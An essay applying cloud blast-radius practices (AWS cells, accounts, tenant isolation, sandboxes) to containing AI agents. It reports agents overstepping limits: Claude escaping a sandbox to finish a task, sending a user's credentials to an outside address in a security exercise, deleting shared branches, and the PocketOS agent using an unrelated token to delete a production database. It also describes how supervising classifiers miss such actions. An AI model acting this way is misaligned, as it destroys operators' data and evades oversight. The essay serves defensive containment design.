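# Cloud Blast-Radius Engineering as a Template for Containing AI Agents

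## What blast radius means and why it is proposed for AI agents

Blast radius is the most that one failure, mistake or compromise can affect before something stops it. Engineers at large cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet, use the term (or its synonym, scope of impact) because they design systems on the assumption that some part will eventually fail. AI developers have since adopted it for AI agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop to carry out a task. An agent can delete files, send messages and make payments, so its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and answers for it, has reason to ask how much harm it could do before anyone stepped in.

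### The cloud practice

AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, compares fault isolation boundaries to a ship's bulkheads. A fault isolation boundary is a line in a system that a failure on one side should not cross. Bulkheads are upright walls that divide a hull into watertight compartments, so that a breach floods only one. The comparison is relevant to AI agents because shipbuilders install bulkheads before anyone knows where a breach will occur, and the bulkheads work the same way whatever caused it.

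AWS's largest boundaries are geographic. An Availability Zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, far enough from neighbouring zones that one flood or power cut should not disable two of them. A Region is a geographic group of at least three zones, and AWS runs each Region independently of the others, with a few exceptions (AWS, 2024). The zones date from 2008 and were first used to protect against physical failures. Engineers soon began releasing new software one zone at a time to contain their own errors as well. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (All Things Distributed, 2018) recounts that AWS also considered running its storage service as a single worldwide system, but gave up the idea because an error could then have spread from one Region to the rest.

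AWS also divides its services internally. Its *Control planes and data planes* defines the control plane as the part that creates, changes and deletes resources, and the data plane as the part that does the everyday work, such as returning a stored file. Data planes are simpler and fail less often, and AWS builds them to keep working when the control plane is down. This protects customers when the control plane fails, but not when a working control plane carries out a bad instruction, which an agent with administrative credentials could issue.

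Boundaries let engineers express a blast radius as a fraction. If ten separate copies of a service share its requests equally, losing one copy affects 10% of requests.

### Two factors of risk

Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The risk is roughly the product of the two. If training makes failures ten times rarer but new permissions make the worst failure a hundred times more damaging, the risk becomes ten times greater.

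Anthropic thinks that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage grows as agents gain capabilities and access. A year before it wrote the account, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. Such access is now routine there, because agents do work that once needed a person or a team, and the company would lose a lot by withholding them. However, in April 2026 Anthropic judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too large for the model to ship.

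The chance of failure is also hard to estimate. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid, and it has seen Claude escape a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) to finish a task. An operator can more easily work out the possible damage, because it depends largely on things the operator can list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says these include credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools and any service that will act on the agent's behalf. It defines the blast radius as whatever one mistake or compromise can reach through them before someone must make a new authorization decision. A warning in the agent's instructions does not remove any of this access. The list is easy to get wrong, though, because an agent that cannot delete a backup directly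 may still have an indirect way to get the same result.

The damage an action causes depends on how easily it can be reversed as well as how far it reaches. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore rates agents separately on reversibility and blast radius. It also rates autonomy, the number of steps between human checkpoints, because greater autonomy makes a harmful action more likely. Under this scheme, an agent that makes irreversible payments with little review needs much tighter containment than one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

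### Supervising each step, or limiting what is possible

An operator can try to limit the damage by having a person check what the agent does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic concluded that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each.

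The 93% figure is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and provides better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at stake, so developers guarding their own systems may well do better. Still, the decline over a session is what fatigue would produce.

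Taken alone, this is an argument for a better supervisor, and Anthropic has built one. Its classifier, a model that reviews each proposed action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and in August 2026 the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. But in earlier tests, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the developers examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to. At that rate, if misses are independent, an agent that attempts ten such actions has about an 84% chance of getting at least one past the classifier.

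A supervisor may also have nothing to notice. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running an internal security exercise tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare an action with the user's wishes did not help, because the instruction had come from the user. Blocking outgoing traffic or access to the credentials file would have worked regardless of who gave the instruction.

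This is why Anthropic prefers containment, meaning limits on what the agent can do, and treats supervision as a further layer inside those limits. Containment can also fail, through a flaw in the barrier or a permitted route that nobody considered. But a barrier without flaws remains equally effective throughout a long session, and no prompt can override it.

### Why the right permissions are hard to state in advance

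A language model that only produces text changes nothing in the world. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) starts from this point and argues for controlling an agent's tools, because the agent has effects only through them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool call works. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request that names one of them and supplies the details. A host program executes the request, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

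Outside systems accept these requests because they come with credentials, such as access tokens. Surapani and colleagues stress that the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. A valid token shows the service which identity is calling, but not whether the user wanted this repository deleted or that invoice paid.

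The classic remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, illustrate the difficulty of applying this rule with the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. A common type of token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safer, but the next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires write access, and a later one might involve another project. Either the operator grants enough access for everything the agent may be asked to do, or the agent keeps stopping to request more, and people tend to approve such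 requests without much scrutiny.

Some requests are too vague to determine the correct permissions, even for a single task. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a software project). Claude began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), however, argues that least privilege is more practical for agents than it ever was for people. Companies assign permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for each task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute a permission set when assigning the work. The agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives. This argument is persuasive for narrow, well-specified tasks, but less so for open-ended ones,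 where the agent discovers part of what it needs as it works.

Current models are also not good at judging what access a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that on AuthBench, a test in which coding agents write minimal file-access policies, leading models both withhold access that a task needs and grant access that it does not. Agents often choose a stronger tool when a weaker one would suffice. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios in which six of the agents did so more than 30% of the time.

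An operator who wants useful work from a general-purpose agent will usually grant it more access than a given task turns out to require. Bounding the consequences means accepting this and limiting the possible loss. Brooker gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues refunds. A fixed rule enforced outside the model limits each order to one refund, which may not exceed the purchase price. The company then knows the most it could refund, even if the agent behaves badly or someone manipulates it. To write the rule, the company had to know what it could not tolerate, which is easier than predicting every legitimate refund.

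*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) includes "Blast Radius Control" in its list of ways to build agents. It nests one limit inside another, from the running program through files and network access to request rates and spending. Tighter limits also rule out some useful work, and Huang and Zhou regard finding the tightest limit that still lets the agent finish its task as the designer's central problem.

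### Harm without a malfunction

One weakness of the cloud comparison is that cloud engineers usually measure a failure by how many customers lose service. Amazon described a December 2025 AWS disruption in those terms, saying it had affected one service in one of 39 Regions. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times had blamed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, for deciding to delete and re-create an environment. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same result with any tool or a person. Even if Amazon is right about the cause, its explanation means that the permissions were wide enough to allow the damage.

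An agent's failure is more often a completed action. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database and the attached backups when a coding agent made a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account, which includes a 30-hour outage. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk and that Railway's interface treated its request like any other authenticated one. Nothing on Railway's side had broken down. The event affected a tiny share of Railway's customers, but the damage to PocketOS was close to total. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface so that customers can reverse a deletion for 48 hours.

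The difference also affects timing. Engineers can cut off a failed part of a cloud service late and still restore service to everyone, but cutting off an agent after it has sent a payment does not reverse the payment. *Airlock* (2026) tests ways of stopping faulty agents in a group. In one case, where agents control household devices, the lamp commands worth preventing began seconds after the alarm, while in the worst runs about one control order in a hundred took 2.3 seconds or longer to reach the busiest site. A bound on an agent must therefore either act before the effect occurs or rely on a way to undo it.

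Where such a bound can be placed depends on who runs the system. Suppose an agent is repairing a company's software. While it edits files on a machine that the company runs, the company can enforce limits in its own infrastructure and test that they hold. When the agent contacts other systems, the company can route its requests through a gateway, which inspects each action and allows or refuses it, but the gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. Once a request reaches a service that the company does not run, such as a code host or a bank, only that service can refuse, cap or reverse it. Railway's 48-hour window is a bound of this kind, and PocketOS could not have added it itself.

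Finally, there may be no bound on the harm. If the agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, no one can undo the disclosure. For harms that are both irreversible and larger than the organisation can accept, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* concludes that detection and recovery are not enough. The operator must either withhold the permission or route the action through a separate path that has its own authorisation and that no agent controls.

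## How cells limit a failure

A cell is a complete, independent copy of a service that has a fixed maximum size and serves only some of the service's customers. Amazon has built services this way for more than a decade. Microsoft's *Deployment Stamps pattern* describes a similar design in which each "stamp" serves a predefined number of tenants (customers who share a service). A cell limits a failure because everything the failure could damage is inside the cell. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a sandbox that lasts for one session, but an agent can often damage things outside its sandbox.

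### The path of a request

Suppose a shop asks an online sales-records service built from cells to record a sale. The request carries a partition key, a value that determines which cell will handle it. Here the key is the shop's customer number. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) advises engineers to choose a key that follows the natural divisions of the work, so that few operations need data from more than one cell.

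A request first reaches a router, which reads the key, looks up the right cell and forwards the request. All the cells share the router, so a fault in it could affect every customer. AWS therefore recommends keeping it as simple as possible. In one design AWS describes, the router keeps its map of customers and cells in memory, so it can keep forwarding requests when the control plane, which writes the map, is down.

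The router can look up a customer's cell in a table that lists every customer. This gives engineers exact control, but the table can become large and slow to load. The router can instead turn the customer's key into an effectively random number (a hash), divide it by the number of cells and use the remainder to pick a cell. This method needs almost no stored information, but going from ten cells to eleven would mean moving about 91% of customers, because their remainders would change. A compromise is to hash customers into tens of thousands of fixed buckets and keep a small table that shows which cell holds each bucket. Adding a cell then means moving only some of the buckets. AWS also recommends a list of exceptions so engineers can send a troublesome customer to a cell of its own.

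The cell processes the request with its own servers and stores the sale in its own database. Ideally, cells share no storage, never call one another and have no information about other cells. The shop uses the same web address as every other customer and cannot tell that the service has cells.

### Ten cells and one fault

In AWS's standard example, ten cells share 100 requests. If one cell fails, the other nine keep working and 90% of requests are unaffected. With a hundred equal cells, 99% would be unaffected.

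The fault might be a bad software update that engineers have so far installed in only one cell, or a customer who sends far more traffic than usual. It might also be a "poison pill", a request that crashes any server that tries to process it. In an undivided service, a customer's program may resend the request after each crash and bring down one server after another. If the service is divided into cells, the router sends every retry to the same cell, so the request never reaches the others.

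The 90% figure depends on the cells having equal shares of the traffic and on the fault striking only one cell. If one cell serves a customer who generates 40% of all requests, its failure affects at least 40% of requests. AWS designed cells mainly to contain overload and bad releases, and they offer little protection when something every cell depends on breaks.

Dividing a service into cells does not automatically make it more reliable on average. If each of ten cells fails as often as the undivided service did, there are ten times as many failures, each a tenth of the size, and the average customer loses as much service as before. AWS argues in its guide that availability improves because small, well-tested cells fail less often and engineers can repair them faster. Both claims are plausible, but the guide offers no measurements to support them. The stronger argument for cells is that they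 make a total outage much less likely.

This containment leaves customers in the failed cell worse off. AWS asks designers whether they would rather have 5% of requests fail for everyone or all requests fail for 5% of customers. Customers can often just try again in the first case, but in the second the affected customers have no service until engineers fix the cell, because cells do not normally take over one another's work.

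### Size, growth and moving customers

Engineers find a cell's breaking point by increasing its traffic until it fails, then set the maximum size safely below that point. They could rarely afford to test a whole large service this way, because they would have to simulate all its customers at once. AWS acknowledges that testing one cell does not test how the complete system behaves, but expects most of the complexity, and so most of the risk, to be inside the cells.

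When existing cells approach their limit, the operator adds a new cell instead of enlarging them. This keeps the blast radius constant as the service grows. If a cell may hold at most 1,000 customers, its failure affects no more than 1,000, whether the service has ten thousand customers or a million.

One customer may outgrow a cell. In AWS's example, a cell can process 10,000 transactions per second and a customer needs more. The operator can add a second element to the partition key to spread that customer's work over several cells. A large customer that still fits in one cell can have a cell to itself. Each cell should also refuse requests above its limit, since accepting them could slow or stop the service for everyone in the cell.

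To move a customer to another cell, the operator copies the customer's data to the new cell while the old copy remains authoritative, makes the new copy authoritative, redirects requests to the new cell, and then deletes the old data. AWS's sample design leaves a marker in the old cell that redirects any client that still contacts it. A move temporarily weakens the separation between cells, because something must be able to read from one and write to the other.

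### What cells cost

Every cell needs spare capacity for surges in demand, and customers in one cell cannot use another cell's idle capacity. Larger cells use their capacity more efficiently, but more customers lose service when one fails.

Cells are also harder to operate. A team that used to look after one copy of its software may have to update, monitor and repair hundreds. Its monitoring must show each cell separately, because an overall error rate of 1% could mean that one cell in a hundred is completely down.

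Some requests need data from many cells. To find the best-selling product across all shops, the service must query every cell and combine the answers, and the result will be incomplete if one cell is unavailable. AWS recommends keeping such requests to a minority of the workload. Its sample design copies changes from all the cells into a central store and runs these queries there. The cells stay independent, but a leak from the central store could expose every customer's data.

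### Physalia, a database with millions of cells

*Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes Physalia, an Amazon system that gives each customer's virtual disk its own cell. The disks belong to Elastic Block Store, a service that keeps a primary copy and a replica of each disk on separate servers. Physalia records which copy is in charge, because the data could become inconsistent if both accepted changes independently. The two servers normally work without Physalia, but they need it if one of them fails or they lose contact. A power or network failure can therefore make thousands of disks need it at once.

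Amazon had previously kept these records in a database that also handled customers' requests to create and manage disks. On 21 April 2011, a mistaken network change made 13% of the disks in one Availability Zone unavailable. The servers holding those disks repeatedly queried the control plane to find out which copy was primary. The queries overloaded the control plane and disrupted disk management across the whole Region. Amazon designed Physalia to stop a local failure from spreading this way.

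Each Physalia cell consists of seven nodes, which are copies of the database software running on different servers. The nodes use Paxos, a procedure in which a majority must accept a change before it takes effect, so a cell can keep working after losing three of them. Physalia's cells are less separate than those in AWS's later guide because each node belongs to many cells, so the control plane tries to give every node a different mix of cells. If a poison pill crashes all seven nodes of one cell, other cells should lose only some of their nodes and keep a majority.

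Each Physalia record needs to be available in only three places: the customer's machine and the two servers that store the disk. The control plane therefore puts a cell's nodes close to these machines in the data centre's network and power system. If a whole row of servers loses power, the customer's machine goes down along with the nodes and has no immediate use for the record. But nodes that are too close together could all fail at once. In the paper's simplified example, all seven nodes are in the same row as the customer's machine, spread over at least three racks and three power supplies, with no majority on any one supply. When a customer attaches the disk to a different machine, the control plane replaces distant nodes with nearer ones, one at a time. This usually takes less than a minute.

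By 2020 Physalia was running in more than 60 Availability Zones. At the site Brooker and colleagues report, the server with a disk's primary copy could reach the record on its first attempt more often after Physalia replaced the older system, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.000077). In a typical installation, 99% of reads took less than 10 milliseconds, and writes usually took less than 50. In simulations of network failures, Physalia reduced the probability of losing access to the record by up to a factor of four compared with a database in a single location.

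These results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of cells. The production comparison covers one site before and after a complete replacement, so the new software and node placement may account for part of the improvement. The simulation used a simplified and outdated model of a data centre. The paper also does not report how many disks a single failure affected in production before and after the change, which would be the most direct measure of blast radius.

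An early incident showed that separating the cells did not protect them from control plane errors. A faulty deployment tool put an old version of the software on a few nodes, which processed some changes incorrectly. The control plane wrongly classified the damaged cells as empty and deleted them. Engineers fixed the problem quickly, with little effect on customers. They then limited how fast the control plane could act and gave operators a button to stop it.

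### A sandbox for each session

For agents, the counterpart of a cell is a sandbox that the operator creates for one session or task and then destroys. Anthropic has three designs for its own products, and AWS sells a fourth, AgentCore Runtime, to companies that run their own agents. The four designs differ in what code inside the sandbox can reach.

| Product | Boundary | What code inside can reach | What remains afterwards |
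|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai code execution | Container on Anthropic's servers | The session's temporary files | None of those files |
| Claude Code | Operating-system restrictions on the user's computer | The user's files for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default | Changes to the project folder |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user shares and approved network addresses | Changes to the shared folders |
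| AgentCore Runtime | Small virtual machine on AWS's servers | Its own files, the agent's AWS credentials and the networks the operator allows | Nothing, unless the operator adds storage |

The claude.ai container uses gVisor, software that handles a program's requests in place of the server's operating-system kernel. The code never runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers apart. This also means that Claude cannot work directly with the user's files.

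A coding agent needs those files, so Claude Code runs on the user's machine and relies on restrictions built into the operating system. Claude can work freely within these restrictions, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. However, a process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each command, so a careless approval or a persuasive malicious instruction can cause a command to run without them. Outside researchers and users also reported several vulnerabilities between mid-2025 and January 2026, three of which exploited code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a settings file in a downloaded project could start an attacker's program as soon as Claude Code opened. Claude Code now processes such files only after the user trusts the folder.

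Cowork is for office workers, who may be unable to judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. Cowork uses a virtual machine that has its own operating system and can access only the folders that the user or the product shares with it. The user can make a folder read-only or allow changes but no deletions. At first, the program that runs the agent was also inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant exceptions. But Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved that program out and kept only code execution inside.

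Anthropic says this made little difference to security because the virtual machine still restricts the code Claude runs. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs that connect Claude to things such as a database on the user's computer. The virtual machine does not restrict them, and administrators must decide which ones to allow. Isolation has also made Cowork harder to oversee because companies' security software cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve logs afterwards.

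AWS's *microVMs* explains that AgentCore gives every session a small virtual machine with its own processor allocation, memory and files. By default, AWS shuts the machine down and clears its memory after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total. Each request carries a session ID, which works much like a partition key. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the ID directs the request to the right machine, but AWS does not check which user the ID belongs to. The operator's application has to check this. If it gave two users the same ID, they would share a machine and session isolation would not protect them from each other.

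Some sandboxes now last much longer. AWS also offers to run each session on a full server in the customer's own account, and InfoQ (2026) reports that these sessions can last up to fourteen days. InfoQ adds that Microsoft gives its hosted agents a virtual machine for each session and restores their files when the session resumes. Saved files help agents with long projects, but they also preserve damage. Anthropic warns that if a malicious instruction gets into an agent's saved memory or a shared folder, the agent may load it every time it starts.

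### Effects outside the sandbox

A sandbox works like a cell as long as the damage stays inside it. If an agent in AgentCore deletes every file it can find on its virtual machine, other sessions continue normally. Anthropic reports that the established isolation components it uses have been dependable and that the flaws were in software it wrote around them. This is one company's account of its own products, but it suggests that operators can isolate files and processes with existing tools.

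Tool calls are different because their effects occur outside the virtual machine. An AgentCore agent can connect to Slack, Zoom, GitHub, AWS services and private company systems. If it deletes a project on GitHub, shutting down the virtual machine will not restore the project.

An agent can still cause damage outside its own session. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the virtual machine can obtain the credentials of the agent's execution role, the identity that determines what the agent may do in AWS. Suppose ten sessions each serve one customer, but all use a role that can change any record in a shared database. If one session crashes, the other nine customers are unaffected, as in the ten-cell example. But if the agent in one session issues a bad delete command, all ten customers could lose their records. To limit the loss to one customer, the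 operator would need to give each session access to only that customer's records, or a separate database like the one in a cell. AWS isolates the virtual machines but makes the operator responsible for these permissions.

Cowork has the same limitation. Anthropic designed it so that a compromised Claude could damage only the shared folder, but notes that this holds only "until the user adds connectors", which link Claude to other services.

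A sandbox can still prevent some outside effects by withholding the credentials and network connections they require. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could not have done so from a sandbox that held no credential for the hosting provider. This protection disappears when the agent needs the credential for its work, and an agent can also send data to the wrong place over a permitted connection.

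A sandbox works most like a cell when the operator can put everything the task needs inside it. A coding agent can work on a copy of a project with a test database of invented records. It can ruin both without affecting the real product, and a person can review the code before anyone uses it. An agent that pays invoices cannot work this way, because its task is to change something outside the sandbox.

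## How accounts and tenants limit reach

An agent that needs credentials for its work can cause damage wherever those credentials are valid. Cloud providers limit that reach with accounts, which are containers for resources and permissions that other accounts can't access unless someone grants it. Companies that sell the same software to many customers separate them in a similar way, treating each customer as a tenant. Both boundaries protect customers from one another well, but they offer a customer much less protection from an agent working for it inside the boundary. PocketOS discovered this in April 2026, when it lost its production database.

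### Crossing an account boundary

AWS (2025) advises customers to keep production systems, which serve real users, in separate accounts from development and testing. By default, one account has no access to another, so if an agent in the testing account tries to delete a production database, AWS blocks the request even though nobody wrote a rule against it. AWS also suggests separate accounts for experiments, with no connection to internal data. People can have the most freedom there because they can do the least damage, and the same reasoning applies to agents.

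A user in one AWS account can act on a resource in another only if policies in both accounts allow it. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer who wants to use a storage bucket in someone else's account. A policy attached to his identity allows him to do anything to the files in that bucket, but the bucket's own policy allows him only to read, write and restore them. Carlos can therefore create and edit files but not delete them. An administrator in his account cannot change this, because the bucket's owner controls the bucket's policy. Carlos could still destroy information by overwriting a file, unless the bucket keeps earlier versions.

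The rule within a single account is looser. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a request is allowed if either the identity's policy or the resource's policy permits it and neither explicitly denies it. A request from another account needs permission from both policies, so one overly permissive policy can expose a database to an agent in the same account but not to an agent in a different one.

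Engineers often work in several accounts, usually through roles that users and programs can take on temporarily. Administrators of the account that owns a role decide who may use it and what it can do. Once an agent takes on a role in the production account, it has all the role's permissions, and the account boundary gives no further protection.

Some roles have very broad access. AWS recommends a "break glass" role in every account for emergencies, which can bypass the usual restrictions. Often one trusted person has the password and another has the hardware key needed to log in, so neither can use the role alone. Tools that install resources across many accounts may also have full administrative access to all of them. An agent that obtains one of these credentials can cause damage in every account the credential covers.

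### Limits on an account's own administrator

A company can group its accounts into an organisation and set limits for all of them. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that a service control policy grants no permissions but sets the maximum that users and roles in an account can have. A request within one account can use only actions that the service control policy permits and that an identity-based or resource-based policy also allows.

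Suppose an operator gives a maintenance agent full administrator permissions in a production account, but a service control policy forbids deleting backups. Neither the agent nor the account's root user, the login with the most power over the account, can delete them. By default, only the organisation's management account can change these policies, so an agent that controls one ordinary account cannot lift the restriction. The policy creates an enforcement point, a place where AWS can block an action whatever the agent intends.

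Service control policies have gaps. They do not restrict the management account, which is one reason AWS advises against running workloads there. They do not restrict certain roles that AWS services use to work with one another. Because they apply only to identities that belong to the organisation, they do not restrict outsiders who get access through a bucket's own policy. An administrator in the management account can also switch the feature off, which removes every service control policy from every account, and switching it on again does not restore them.

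The policies can also block legitimate work. A ban on deleting backups stops even an engineer with a good reason to delete one, unless the policy makes an exception. AWS recommends trying each new policy on a few accounts first, because a mistake could lock people out of services they need.

### How shared software keeps tenants apart

AWS enforces the boundary between accounts, but the company that built the shared software is usually responsible for the boundary between tenants. The strength of the tenant boundary therefore depends on how the company designed it. AWS describes three models for isolating tenants.

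| Model | What each tenant has | What keeps tenants apart | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ("silo") | Its own copy of the service's resources | A role for each tenant that covers only that tenant's resources | Many copies to manage |
| Pooled | A share of common servers and storage | Temporary credentials that cover one tenant | A programming error can expose another tenant's data |
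| Mixed ("bridge") | Some resources of its own and a share of others | A combination of the two methods | Two kinds of isolation to maintain |

AWS's *Preventing cross tenant access* shows how the pooled model works with Lambda, a service that runs code on request. Suppose several shops use the same accounting software. When an employee logs in, their requests carry a signed token that identifies their shop. The software runs under a role that can open every shop's records. Before opening any, it exchanges the token for temporary credentials that cover only that shop, then uses them to fetch the data.

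If a programmer forgets the exchange and uses the broad role directly, a wrong customer number could return another shop's accounts. AWS warns that requiring a login does not by itself isolate tenants, and recommends a shared mechanism that applies the rules so that developers don't each have to remember them. With separate resources, the equivalent mistake is less dangerous because the role has no access to other tenants.

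Software companies still like pooling because it is cheaper and easier to operate. AWS's *Implementing pool isolation*, an older guide, says that the available security tools often do not match how tenants share a resource. For example, a permission may cover a whole database table when each tenant owns only some of its rows. Many companies compromise by pooling only some resources. In AWS's *The bridge model*, all tenants share the web servers that receive their requests, but each has its own application and storage. A company can also give its busiest customers separate resources and pool the rest.

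A newer Lambda option, described in AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, gives each tenant its own running environment, so data left in memory by one tenant's request is never available to another's. But all the environments share one role, so the code must still obtain narrower credentials to keep tenants' stored records separate. AgentCore's sessions have the same weakness.

AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* proposes a similar exchange for agents that serve several tenants. The agent calls its tools through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data. The server receives the tenant's identity and obtains credentials for that tenant alone. This is safer than letting the model choose which records to open, provided the identity comes from the user's login. If the server accepted a tenant name written by the model, a malicious instruction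 could make the model name another tenant.

### The customer's own agent

All these mechanisms check whether the tenant making a request owns the data. An agent that uses its user's credentials to delete that user's data passes the check, because the request comes from the data's owner.

Tenant isolation can therefore keep a deletion like the one at PocketOS from reaching a hosting provider's other customers, but it does not limit how much the affected customer loses.

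That customer may also have tenants of its own. PocketOS, for example, served car rental businesses that relied on its production database. Giving each business a separate database would have limited the damage from a single deletion, but the agent could still have used its token to delete them all, one after another.

Tenant isolation still matters for agents. If an attacker takes over one customer's agent, isolation should stop that agent from reading other customers' records. It works less well when one agent holds credentials for several tenants. A bookkeeper's agent with access to five clients' accounts could copy one client's figures into another client's account, and each request would look legitimate.

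### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the most detailed description in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written before the data was recovered. Abdelwahab responded for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab largely agree about what happened but differ over the permissions and backups that Railway offered.

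According to Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

Crane says the agent then looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token effectively had full powers. Abdelwahab confirms that this token covered everything in the account, but says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which type to choose.

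These positions are closer than they look. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists for scripts limit where the holder can act, but he mentions none that limit the holder to one kind of action, such as managing domains. A staging-only token would have prevented the deletion. However, PocketOS may have needed a production token to manage the domains its customers used, and even a token limited to production might not have prevented the deletion.

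The agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, with one call. When Crane asked why, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation of its earlier action is weak evidence of the cause. But the permissions would have been just as dangerous whatever the agent's reason, because the token worked in both of PocketOS's separate environments.

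The backups disappeared along with the database. Crane says that Railway kept them in the same volume, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the call also deleted the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. Crane had not recovered any data from those copies when he wrote, and he says that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

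By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane says he spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were no longer in PocketOS's database, but its payment system continued to bill them.

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) cites a 27 April post in which Crane said Railway's chief executive had told him so, and reports that the restoration was apparently complete. Abdelwahab also says that PocketOS has all its data back. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked, but Crane had harshly criticized Railway and had little reason to exaggerate its success. Abdelwahab does not identify the copy that Railway used, but the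 agent's token had not been able to destroy it.

### What Railway changed

Railway had already built a way to reverse deletions. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explains what happened when a customer deleted a volume through the website. Railway checked that the user was an administrator and asked for a second login factor if the user had set one up. It then scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the administrators, who could cancel it before Railway erased the disk.

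The agent's call took an older route that skipped the delay. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms that deletions through the website already had a grace period and this call did not. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route and now delays the deletion of backups too. It also said it would clarify each token's scope.

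The delay would probably have saved PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes. It is less useful if an agent deletes something that nobody looks at for a week. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, a signal can also skip the rest of the wait and start the deletion immediately. The 48-hour wait is therefore guaranteed only if the agent's credential cannot send that signal. The delay also doesn't protect records that an agent deletes or overwrites without deleting the volume.

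### Designs that would have limited the loss

PocketOS could have kept production in a separate account. On AWS, that would have stopped an agent with only staging credentials from deleting the production volume. However, the agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. If that token had belonged to the production account, separating the accounts would have made no difference. Separate accounts work only if the company also keeps production credentials off any machine where the agent can read them.

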